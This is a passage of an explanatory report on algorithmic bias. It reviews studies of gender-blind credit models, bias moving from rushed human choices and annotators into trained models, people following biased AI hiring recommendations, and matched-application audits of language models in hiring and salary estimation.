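*Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on how the law affects this problem. In Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley*, Kelley recalls that the idea came from people in the finance industry who said they followed the rules but still saw discriminatory outcomes for women. The study compares three legal regimes. Singapore lets lenders collect gender and use it in their models. The European Union lets them collect it but not use it as a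 feature in individual decisions. The United States forbids lenders from collecting or using it for loans other than mortgages.

The researchers used public data from Home Credit, an international lender, on more than 300,000 borrowers in a country that allows lenders to use gender. They trained models to predict default under each regime's restrictions, using both machine learning and traditional methods such as logistic regression. They then compared the resulting loan decisions and profits.

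INSEAD Knowledge explains the main result with a simplified case. Suppose a woman with three years of work experience is as creditworthy as a man with five, and a man with three falls below the lender's threshold. About 80 per cent of past borrowers worldwide are men, so a model that isn't given applicants' sex mostly learns how experience relates to repayment among men. It rejects all applicants with three years of experience, including women who would have repaid.

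To measure discrimination, the researchers compared men's and women's positive predictive values, meaning the share of approved applicants who repay. If the women a lender approves repay more often than the men, the lender may be holding women to a higher standard. By this measure, banning the use of gender increased discrimination nearly 2.8 times. It also reduced profit by about 0.25 per cent, a loss so small that a lender might never look for the cause. In one simulation, described in Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, letting the lender use gender cut the rejection rate for women by 30 to 50 per cent and left the rate for men unchanged.

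The figure of 2.8 is a ratio and doesn't show how large the gap is. It could describe a gap that grows from 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points or one that grows from 5 to 14. Repayment rates among approved borrowers can also differ when a lender applies the same standard to everyone, because one group contains more very safe applicants. The comparison between regimes is more convincing than any single gap because the applicants are the same each time. However, it is a simulation of laws on one lender's data, and the direction of the result depends on women in this market repaying more reliably than similar men. Where men repay more reliably than similar women, a model that used gender could approve fewer women.

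The study found that removing gender causes harm in logistic regression by distorting the weights of the remaining features. In machine learning, the harm came mainly from changes in how the training procedure created and selected features. Some features predict default well only in combination with gender, so a procedure that cannot use gender tends to discard them. Even so, the machine-learning models discriminated less than the traditional ones under all three regimes. They also predicted better and earned more.

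Lenders that may collect gender but not use it in decisions can partly correct the bias by rebalancing the training data, either removing some men or adding more examples of women. In the simplified case, women then make up a larger share of the borrowers with three years of experience, so the model approves everyone with three years. More women get loans, but so do some men who will default. Where the law allows it, a lender can go further and train separate models for men and women. Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024), in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, found that doing this at a large Mexican lender could make credit allocation fairer with little effect on how well the model predicted.

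Deleting gender from a hiring model's data can also disadvantage women. In an example from Gradient Institute's *Ignorance isn't bliss*, it reduced women's share of the selected applicants from 27 to 17 per cent.

### When hiding the group works

In other conditions, a blind model works as its builders hope. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) includes simulations that Baumann and four colleagues first published in 2023. The researchers generated the data, so they knew the type and strength of the bias in each data set. They trained one model with group membership and another without it, and compared the results as the bias increased.

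Two of the simulations placed the bias in a feature, the test scores used in college admissions. In one, the scores were accurate, but past disadvantage had left one group with weaker skills. Hiding group membership from the model had no effect, because the scores already reflected the difference in skills. In the other, the groups were equally skilled, but the test understated one group's skills. A model given group membership compensated for this and treated the groups equally, though it lost a little accuracy. A model without that information lost more accuracy and was less fair by every measure used.

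For example, suppose the test takes ten points off everyone in group B, and the people who score 60 are split evenly between groups A and B. Those from A have a true skill of 60, and those from B have a true skill of 70. A model that can't see which group people belong to can only give them all the average, 65, which overrates those from A and underrates those from B.

The other two simulations put the bias in the labels of a lending model, while the features were equally distributed among men and women. In one, women repaid less often because of structural discrimination. In the other, men and women were equally creditworthy, but the records favoured men, as could happen if bank clerks were more lenient about men's deadlines. The blind model approved men and women at equal rates in both. When the records were wrong, it removed the unfairness completely, as measured against true creditworthiness.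 Several more sophisticated corrections failed in that case because they equalise error rates between groups, and errors were measured against the faulty records.

Hiding the group worked in the lending simulations because the permitted features carried no information about it. The hiring example was in the same position before the employer added the school sport. Few real loan files are like that. From the other variables in the Home Credit data, Kelley and colleagues could predict an applicant's gender with up to 91 per cent accuracy, according to INSEAD Knowledge. (That is less impressive than it sounds if 80 per cent of the applicants are men, since guessing "man" every time would then be 80 per cent accurate.)

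The source of the bias also determines whether a proxy does harm. A proxy for group membership helps the model reproduce bias if the labels are biased against the group, but it can help the model correct the error if another feature understates the group's ability or reliability. An organisation usually can't tell from its data which problem it has. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) points out that the two kinds of label bias in Baumann's simulations are mathematically equivalent and differ only in the assumed source of the bias. Yet they may call for different responses. If the records understate women's creditworthiness, equal approval rates correct a mistake. If women repay less often because of injustice elsewhere, a lender that equalises approval rates is choosing to disregard a real difference in risk, and more of its loans will go unpaid.

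### Why correcting a model may be unlawful

An organisation that uses a protected characteristic to correct its model may be committing disparate treatment. In US lending, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to consider such characteristics in any system for evaluating creditworthiness. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with about 80,000 loans from a US online lender. A model trained on the lender's own features, without race or gender, overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Adding race and gender corrected both errors. It would also have raised approval rates by 1.5 percentage points for women and lowered them by 3 points for Black applicants, so leaving out these characteristics does not always harm the disadvantaged group.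 On the paper's reading of the law, the lender's uncorrected prices could amount to disparate impact, while the corrected model would be disparate treatment.

A lender that works in several countries can try to avoid this conflict by training a model to predict gender where it may collect gender data, then using the predictions where it may not. In the Home Credit simulations, this reduced discrimination by almost 70 per cent and raised profit by 0.15 per cent. Kelley and colleagues present their remedies as legally permissible, but scoring people by their predicted gender is hard to distinguish in substance from scoring them by gender.

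Prince and Schwarcz suggest requiring models that isolate the predictive power of permitted variables. One way is to include group membership during training and neutralise it afterwards. In the hiring example, a model trained with group membership would give the school sport no weight. The employer could then replace the two group scores, 0.9 and 0.7, with their average. Every suited applicant would score 0.8, and the 500 places would again split evenly. This would not help the bank's part-time workers, because any single score would be wrong for at least one sex.

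These methods also require someone to hold data on protected characteristics, at least for training. In MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019), Andrew Selbst, co-author of *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, urged caution about changing the law to let lenders include race and gender in their models. He argued that bad actors could use this information to discriminate in ways that would be very hard to police, and that the change might also harm nonbinary and trans people. The European approach partly meets the first objection, because lenders can use the data to check their models but not to score applicants. But that restriction also rules out the most direct correction for a feature that means different things for men and women.

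## Experiments on people whose choices train a model

The biased screeners in the hiring example were invented. Researchers can test whether unintended bias passes from real people into a model by watching people make choices, training a model on those choices and comparing the two. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) is the most complete attempt. Its participants chose films to watch, not people to hire, so the experiments test whether bias passes into a model but do not measure how large the effect is in recruitment.

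### What people choose and what they want

A company that trains a model on people's clicks usually assumes that people click on what they want. Agan and colleagues argue that this assumption fails when people choose quickly. Stereotypes and gut reactions work fast, so a hurried person may favour their own group more than they would after some thought. A model trained on hurried choices then learns a bias that the person would not endorse.

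They express this in a formula. Let u be how much a person would value an item on reflection. Let g be 1 if the item comes from someone outside the person's group and 0 if it comes from someone inside it. The chance of choosing the item is then

logistic(u × (1 − b × g)),

where the logistic function converts any number into a probability, and b is the strength of the bias. The main assumption is that b is larger for fast choices than for slow ones. Take an item with u = 1. If it comes from the person's own group, the chance is 73 per cent. If it comes from another group, the chance is 71 per cent when b = 0.1 (slow) and 62 per cent when b = 0.5 (fast).

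The formula is only an illustration. When u is negative, as it would be for a film that most people skip, a larger b makes people more likely to choose the other group's item, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Under the theory, slow choices can also be prejudiced. Agan and colleagues use "preferences" as shorthand for considered choices, and accept that nobody can observe what a person truly wants.

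*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the same mismatch between a model's training target and its users' goal in expert work. A model meant to automate a radiologist's work predicts the diagnosis the radiologist makes in the moment, but the hospital wants the one the radiologist would reach on reflection.

### Choosing films against the clock

Participants saw film recommendations three at a time, each with a name attached ("Amanda A. recommends..."), and picked four films from a pool of 42. They expected a link to watch one of their choices, which gave them some reason to choose carefully. The reviews were real, but the researchers randomly assigned the names, which signalled race and gender. Any consistent preference among participants for recommenders of their own race or gender therefore came from the names, not the films.

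The researchers also randomly assigned time pressure. Rushed participants heard that they had five minutes, which was not much time, and watched a clock count down in milliseconds. The others heard that they had 15 minutes, which was plenty, and their clock counted in minutes.

The first experiment had 981 participants, recruited to match the racial make-up of the United States. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. For unrushed participants, the paper's text gives a gap of 1.4 points, while its regression table gives 0.9 points, which is not statistically significant. In the table, the difference between the two conditions is 2.1 points, which is significant at the 5 per cent level.

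Agan and colleagues then trained one model on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones. Both predicted which films a person would choose, using ten features that included the race and gender of the participant and the recommender. The researchers justified including race by arguing that commercial models have enough other data to reconstruct it from proxies. They tested both models on the same participants, whose choices they had held back from training. The model trained on rushed choices ranked own-group films 2.7 places above the others, compared with about 1 place for the model trained on unrushed choices.

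The second experiment used 753 white men, to make each participant's own group simpler to define. This time their choices showed no detectable bias in either condition, but both models still ranked own-group films higher.

| Experiment | Condition | Own-group preference in people's choices | Own-group advantage in the model's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (981 people) | Unrushed | 1.4 points (0.9 in the regression table) | 1.0 place |
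| 1 (981 people) | Rushed | 3.1 points | 2.7 places |
| 2 (753 white men) | Unrushed | 0.8 points, not significant | 1.9 places |
| 2 (753 white men) | Rushed | 0.5 points, not significant | 3.3 places |

### Why a small bias grows in a ranking

In the second experiment, unrushed participants chose about 12.4 per cent of the films recommended by outsiders and 13.2 per cent of those recommended by their own group. Each choice is a yes or no that depends mostly on taste and chance, so a gap of 0.8 percentage points is hard to distinguish from luck.

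A model averages out that noise. It scores each film by how often people chose similar films in the past, so two films that differ only in the recommender's group might get scores of 0.132 and 0.124. The model lowers the score of every film an outsider recommends, for every user, including users who have no bias. Agan and colleagues compare this to stereotyping.

Ranking then discards the size of the gap between scores. If 42 films were alike in every other way, and each group had recommended 21 of them, all 21 own-group films would come first. Their average position would be 11, compared with 32 for the rest, although the scores differ by less than a hundredth. In the experiment, other features such as genre and rating also moved films up and down, so the gap in position was only a few places. Ranking also discarded the size of the score gap when the invented employer filled 500 interview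 places from the top of a list.

Agan and colleagues illustrate the averaging with a simulation in which own-group items have a true advantage of one percentage point. With 500 observations, the average p-value (the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no true gap) was 0.122 for the clicks and 0.015 for a model's predictions of them. Researchers usually call a p-value below 0.05 significant, so the gap would typically count as significant only in the predictions.

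The predictions look more precise because the model has dropped the variation it cannot explain, not because there is more evidence about people. A gap that arose by chance in the training data would also affect the model's averages and rankings. The second experiment therefore shows that the models favoured one group, but not that the men who trained them did. It also gives little support to the theory about speed. The men's measured preference was slightly smaller when they were rushed, but the model trained on their rushed choices was the more biased of the two.

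Even if an employer finds no significant disparity in its past decisions, a ranking trained on them may not be neutral. This applies whether the gap in those decisions was real or accidental.

*Automating Automaticity* is a working paper and appears to have no journal version. In 2025 Agan registered a larger rerun under the same title, which may improve the evidence on speed. It has two experiments of 1,600 white men each. Rushed participants get five minutes in one and one minute in the other, because the researchers do not know how much pressure it takes to make people choose automatically. The design can detect a difference of 2.1 points between rushed and unrushed participants, about the size of the original effect. The registry entry contained no results when the researchers last updated it, in July 2025.

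### Two rankings on Facebook

To see whether the pattern exists outside the laboratory, Agan and colleagues compared two Facebook rankings. News Feed orders friends' posts and learns from behaviour such as scrolling and liking. People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from decisions about whom to add. In a survey of 300 users, people reported giving more thought to adding friends than to interacting with posts, so the theory predicts more bias in News Feed.

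In the US audit, 662 users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each personal post among the first 60 items in their feed. Interviewers recorded the apparent race of the person who posted it. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those from their own racial group appeared 1.19 places higher. The researchers also checked People You May Know with 436 of the users. They found no such advantage there and could rule out one larger than about 0.2 places.

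An audit of 200 users in India, with Hindus and Muslims as the groups, gave similar results. Posts by members of a user's own group ranked 1.11 places higher in News Feed. The estimate for friend suggestions was close to zero, but too imprecise to exclude an own-group advantage of 0.8 places.

Users did not say they preferred posts from their own group. None of the 50 people the researchers asked about the study's purpose mentioned race, so users did not seem to be hiding such a preference. Family ties did not explain the result, because own-group posts also ranked higher among non-relatives.

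The comparison is still weaker evidence than the film experiments, because nobody assigned users or rankings at random and the researchers could not inspect Facebook's models or training data. The two rankings differ in many ways besides how much thought users give them. For example, News Feed orders posts by people the user has already accepted as friends, whereas People You May Know orders people the user might add. The measures also differ. Users rated how much they wanted to see each post, but they rated how familiar each suggested friend was, which is a poor substitute for wanting to add that person. The audit results are consistent with the theory, but also with several other explanations.

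Agan and colleagues suggest two remedies. A platform could ask a small sample of users what they want to see, find where their clicks differ from their answers, and adjust its rankings for everyone. It could also compare quick behaviour, such as pausing on a post, with slower behaviour, such as writing a comment, and use the difference to estimate the bias. An employer might similarly have a panel carefully review a sample of applications that recruiters had sifted quickly, although this would reveal only the part of the bias that disappears when people take time to think.

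### Annotators and African American English

People choose films for their own enjoyment, and their choices become training labels as a by-product. Many other labels come from annotators, whom organisations pay to read examples and attach the "right" answer. The best-studied case is toxic language, where annotators mark posts as offensive or harmless and a model learns to do the same.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used annotated collections, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. They used software to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. The estimates correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (r = .42) and "abusive" in the second (r = .35).

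They then trained a model on each collection and counted its false alarms.

| Training data | False alarm | Tweets in African American English | Tweets in White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | Harmless tweet classed as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second collection | Tweet wrongly classed as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

A false alarm here is a tweet that a model marked as offensive although the annotators had not. The models had therefore gone beyond repeating individual labels and learned to associate the dialect with offence. Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the first model was more accurate on tweets in African American English (94.3 per cent) than on the others (87.5 per cent). This was presumably because annotators had marked so many of the tweets in African American English as offensive that "offensive" was usually the matching label.

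The model trained on the first collection was also biased on a separate set of tweets whose writers had reported their own race. It was 1.5 times as likely to class a tweet as offensive if the writer was African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, likewise warn that such systems may discriminate against the groups often targeted by abuse.

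These correlations do not separate the annotators' influence from other causes. The creators of the first collection searched Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech, so the tweets they collected may not be typical of either dialect. Sap and colleagues also assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

Their experiment comes closer to identifying the cause. They gave 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of annotators. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The third was asked to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the share of "yes" answers changed as follows.

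| What annotators were told | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both prompts significantly reduced ratings of offence to anyone, but only the prompt about race significantly reduced ratings of offence to the annotator. The tweets had not changed, so many annotators who saw only the text had probably misread ordinary dialect as rudeness, which fits unintended bias better than hostility. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some annotators may also have softened their answers to avoid looking prejudiced. The experiment shows that the labels can improve, but the researchers did not train a model on the new labels, so they did not measure how much a model would improve.

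### Which annotators, and in what state of mind

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) gives reasons to doubt that hiring a more diverse group of annotators would be enough to prevent biased labels. In the study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and completed questionnaires about their beliefs. White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English. Beliefs mattered more, especially for posts that were hostile to Black people. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated those posts as much less racist (r = −.57) and posts in African American English as slightly more racist (r = .09).

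In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, and conservatives again rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. People report these beliefs openly, so this part of the evidence concerns prejudice that annotators can describe as well as bias they fail to notice.

Sap and colleagues also tested Perspective, a commercial toxicity detector from Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (.29) than with those of annotators who scored low (.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers call the analysis a pilot.

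Statistical corrections for unrepresentative annotators face a related difficulty, because their effect depends on which characteristics are balanced. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) proposes balancing annotators' characteristics in the training data to match the population a model will serve. Balancing by race would have had little effect on the ratings of the posts in African American English, which Black and White annotators rated similarly. It could have had some effect on the ratings of the anti-Black posts, which Black annotators found slightly more offensive than White annotators did. Balancing by political views might have had a larger effect.

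The newest experiment suggests that labels also depend on what annotators have in mind when they start. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Sixty of them first talked to a chatbot about their own experience, and it turned the conversation into a short personal account that they could consult while rating. This group rated the posts as more harmful, at 3.12 on a five-point scale compared with 2.78 in the control group. The share of "clearly harmful" ratings rose from 9.5 to 17.3 per cent.

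Recruiting people with direct experience of the topic, by contrast, made no significant difference to harm ratings. The conversation also reduced agreement between annotators, which suggests that it did not simply steer everyone towards one answer. Munir and colleagues chose posts where background was most likely to matter, so the effect on ordinary posts would probably be smaller. They also did not train a model on the ratings. Still, their results and the film experiments both indicate that an organisation influences its labels through the working conditions it sets, including time limits and instructions, as well as through the people it hires.

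Replacing the annotators with language models would not avoid the problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models tested rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated. All 19 also rated the writers as less hireable, and the gap was statistically significant in 14.

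### People who follow a biased recommendation

In many organisations, people now decide after seeing a model's recommendation. Employers often present this human review as a safeguard. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard at the University of Washington with 528 participants and 1,526 rounds of résumé screening.

In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded rounds in which anyone picked them. Names and student society memberships signalled race, and all the candidates appeared to be men. In the remaining rounds, participants picked three of the four qualified candidates, so they always chose two from one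 racial group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often the two were White.

The recommendations were simulated. In the moderate condition, they favoured White candidates about as often as three real language models had done in a separate screening exercise, or reversed that preference. In the severe condition, they backed every candidate on one side and nobody on the other. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, the results were:

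| Recommendations | Model favoured White candidates | People favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe, towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate, against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe, against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People matched the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only a little. The figure of 90 per cent applies only to severe bias in high-status jobs. It is not the share of chosen candidates who were White, because even a participant who always followed the model had to pick one candidate from the group it did not favour. At 90 per cent, about 95 per cent of the White candidates and 55 per cent of the others got an interview, an impact ratio of 0.58. With the moderate bias, the rates were 87.5 and 62.5 per cent, a ratio of 0.71. Both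 ratios are below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

Thinking poorly of the recommendations only partly protected participants from their influence. Those who rated the recommendations as low in quality were still 44.6 per cent less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the model severely favoured non-White candidates than when they had no recommendation.

The set-up probably made people follow the model more often than they would in a real office. The researchers recruited participants online, and most had little or no hiring experience. The researchers also chose résumés of similar quality, so following the model rarely meant passing over a clearly better candidate, and its recommendation was a convenient way to break a tie. But the doctors in the study of health-care software had patients' real needs to consider, and they also did little to correct the software's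 scores.

Half of the design tested whether taking an Implicit Association Test before screening would help. Participants who first took a test linking race and status tended to make fewer stereotypical choices. For high-status jobs, their preference for Black candidates was 13 per cent higher than among people who screened first, which is the paper's headline figure. This is a trend, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Participants' test scores did not predict their decisions, which is consistent with wider doubts about what such scores predict. If the effect is real, the test may have worked by reminding participants about stereotypes, and a simpler reminder might work just as well.

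### From the decision back to the data

Decisions influenced by one model can become labels for the next if an organisation stores them. The third film experiment by Agan and colleagues comes closest to testing this loop. They used the model trained on rushed choices in the second experiment to order films for a new group of white men. Other participants saw the films in random order. The own-group preference was 0.8 points with random ordering (not significant) and 4.3 points with the model's ordering.

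People tend to start at the top of a list, so a biased ranking changes what they notice before any bias of their own affects their choices. Agan and colleagues call the combination of these two biases a "double penalty". The experiment tested how people's choices affect a model and how the model then affects other people's choices, but the researchers did not train another model on those new choices. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute predicts in its summary of the paper that quick reactions to ranked items will reinforce the ranking and that "the cycle will continue".

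Any effect on a later hiring model is therefore an inference. If an employer's recruiters behaved like the participants who saw moderately biased recommendations, it would record 87.5 per cent of qualified White applicants and 62.5 per cent of equally qualified others as "selected for interview". A new model trained on those labels, with features that reveal both qualifications and race, would give the two groups scores of 0.875 and 0.625. Ranking by score would then put every qualified White applicant ahead of every other applicant. The records would attribute each decision to a recruiter, so the employer could easily mistake the first model's bias for independent human judgement.

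*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases compound in this way, making each new model more distorted than the last. The experiments support a narrower claim. In the résumé study, human review did not increase the bias, because people copied moderate bias and slightly weakened severe bias. In the hiring example, the bias grows because of the ranking, and a cut-off score of 0.5 would again remove that growth.

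The loop also depends on using decisions people made with a model's recommendations as labels for the next model. An employer could instead ask recruiters to judge a random sample of applicants before seeing any recommendation, and train the next model only on those judgements. In the résumé study, people who worked without recommendations showed no significant racial preference. Recruiters in real firms may be biased, and the new model would then learn their bias, but it would not also learn the old model's.

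## Tests of language models with matched applications

In the résumé-screening experiment, the moderate recommendations imitated the preferences of three real language models. Researchers measure such preferences with matched-application tests, which economists first used on human employers. A language model learns from a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, during pre-training. Alignment training then changes how it responds. The training data usually doesn't include the employer's own records. An employer that screens applicants with such a model takes on whatever associations the text contained, and whatever the developer did about them, without having chosen either.

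### The original tests on employers

In the early 2000s, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Résumés with distinctively White names, such as Emily and Greg, received 50 per cent more callbacks than equivalent résumés with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal (Kline, Rose and Walters, *A Discrimination Report Card*, 2024). The callback rates were about 9.7 and 6.5 per cent, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67.

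That test sampled whichever jobs appeared in the newspapers, so it provided little evidence about any particular firm. In a much larger test, reported in 2022 in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers, covering up to 125 entry-level jobs at each. They sent four pairs of applications for every job, and each pair had one application with a Black name and one with a White name.

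Employers contacted 24 per cent of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, from roughly 25 to 23 per cent. The impact ratio is about 0.92, so the disparity would pass the four-fifths rule even though the experiment leaves little doubt that the names caused it.

Discrimination also varied widely between firms. The most biased fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating and expected about one of those identifications to be wrong. Men and women did equally well on average because firms that favoured men were offset by firms that favoured women.

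### What the design isolates

The researchers assign names at random, so the Black-named and White-named applications have the same qualifications on average. Any gap in replies must come from the names or from chance. The test therefore measures disparate treatment, whatever the motive. It does not establish that race alone caused the gap, because a name can also suggest someone's education, income or citizenship, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues note in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026).

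The design works even better on a language model because the model can read the same résumé under two names in separate requests, with no record of the other version. A recruiter who received both would become suspicious. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this advantage in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* to adapt the 2022 experiment to 14 models. Each model read a real job posting and an invented candidate's profile, then answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

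The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. It gave both profiles the same answer in 94 per cent of pairs. It accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. That is almost exactly the overall gap among the human employers, although Gao and colleagues compare it with a narrower estimate of 1.6 points within employers.

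Because matched applications hold qualifications equal, a test that uses them can rule out a response to names and still miss a requirement that burdens one group without good reason. The imaginary firm that required five years of unbroken employment would pass such a test, since it treated men and women with the same work history alike.

Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, had two language models score 100 job interview transcripts from India and 100 from the UK, after replacing names and places with neutral placeholders. The Indian transcripts scored lower on every measure, including how hireable the speaker seemed. Differences in vocabulary, sentence length and readability explained only part of the gap. The researchers then put names back into the Indian transcripts to signal different genders, castes and regions. The names made no significant difference, so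 a test that varied only names would have missed the gap between the Indian and UK transcripts.

However, the comparison between countries is less convincing than a matched test because it does not control for other differences between the groups. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 from one university. The other group spoke English as a first language, and half of them were 30 or older. The models may have been responding to fluency or work experience, which an employer might reasonably value, rather than to cultural style.

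### Audits that disagree

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. Webster's *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that the models preferred résumés with White-associated names over those with Black-associated names in 85 per cent of tests, and that Black men fared worst. Keita and colleagues report that the models favoured female-associated names in only 11 per cent of cases. These percentages show how often one group was preferred, not by how much, so they cannot be compared directly with a gap in callback rates.

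Removing names might not make embedding models neutral. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) reports that all nine models tested encoded substantial information about gender, and that deleting gendered words from biographies did not fully remove it. The remaining words act as proxies for gender, like the many weak features in the hiring example.

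Other audits found a different pattern. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), published by An, Huang and colleagues in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, tested models on about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. Each résumé combined work experience, education and skills drawn at random from realistic distributions with a name that signalled race and gender. The models scored women higher and Black men lower. An average for all Black applicants could hide this difference by combining the women's advantage with the men's disadvantage. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with applications for teaching jobs and found moderate disparities by race and gender.

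In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White candidates by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White candidates. Nine favoured Black candidates, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, although the two smallest of these gaps could be due to chance because the audit ran so many tests. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, and the other two showed no clear preference.

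In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten models with publicly available weights, which employers can run on their own hardware. Each model chose between two candidates for a vacancy. The researchers changed one candidate's name to signal race and gender, and the graduation year to signal age. The models tended to prefer Black, female and younger candidates. In a larger audit, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) also found that women and Black candidates were favoured, while disabled candidates were penalised.

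Keita and colleagues found the opposite for gender when they asked about pay. They turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into 12 versions, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent.

| Audit | Models | How the group was signalled | Task | Result |
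|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Names | Match résumés to jobs | White names ahead in 85% of tests, female names in 11% |
| An and colleagues | GPT and other models | Names | Score résumés | Women higher, Black men lower |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Language models | Race and gender cues | Assess teaching applicants | Moderate disparities |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | Names | Offer a phone interview | White +2.1 points, men +1.9 |
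| Gao and colleagues | 13 later models | Names | Offer a phone interview | Black from about 0 to +3.0 points, women from about 0 to +5.8 |
| Bone and colleagues | 10 aligned models | Names, graduation year | Choose one of two | Mostly favour Black, female and younger candidates; older −1.2 to −12.7 points |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 aligned models | Group stated outright | Choose one of two | Women +13%, Black +8%, disabled −6% |
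| Keita and colleagues | 5 models | Names, pronouns, descriptive wording | Estimate a salary | Men +1.0% to +2.8% |

### Why the direction changes

Results differ partly because the models differ. OpenAI's models went from favouring White candidates in 2023 to slightly favouring Black candidates in 2024, and GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant preference by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment training first overcorrected the bias in the original training text and then improved. That would fit the figures, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 in their audit, so the start of the trend is based on a single model.

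Bias also varies with the task. Two of the audits tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In one, a DeepSeek model was 2.1 percentage points more likely to offer a phone interview to women than to men. In the other, a DeepSeek model estimated higher salaries for men. A woman might therefore be more likely to get an interview but receive a lower offer. An employer that checked only who got interviews would miss the salary gap.

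The male and female résumés in the salary test differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. A man might be described as "decisive" and a "technical lead", and a woman as "empathetic" and a "people manager", because real references tend to describe men and women in such terms. To separate the effect of names from that of wording, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and combined each kind of name with each kind of wording.

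Suppose a model estimates $80,000 for a woman with female-coded wording, $80,400 for a man with the same wording and $81,000 for a man with male-coded wording. The name and pronouns account for $400 of the $1,000 gap, and the wording accounts for $600. In the actual tests, male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and assigned role. Male names and pronouns clearly raised it in four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

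How much of the salary gap counts as bias depends on how one interprets the wording. A technical lead and a people manager may do different work, so different salaries could be justified. But if referees describe equally able men and women in different words, the words are a proxy for gender, and a model that bases salaries on them passes on the referees' bias.

A finding of little or no bias also needs checking. Webster audited eight widely used AI tools and found that several of those that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. A tool that gives nearly everyone the same score will treat groups equally, whether or not it can judge applicants' qualifications. Webster calls this the "illusion of neutrality" and argues that an audit should also test whether a tool can do its job.

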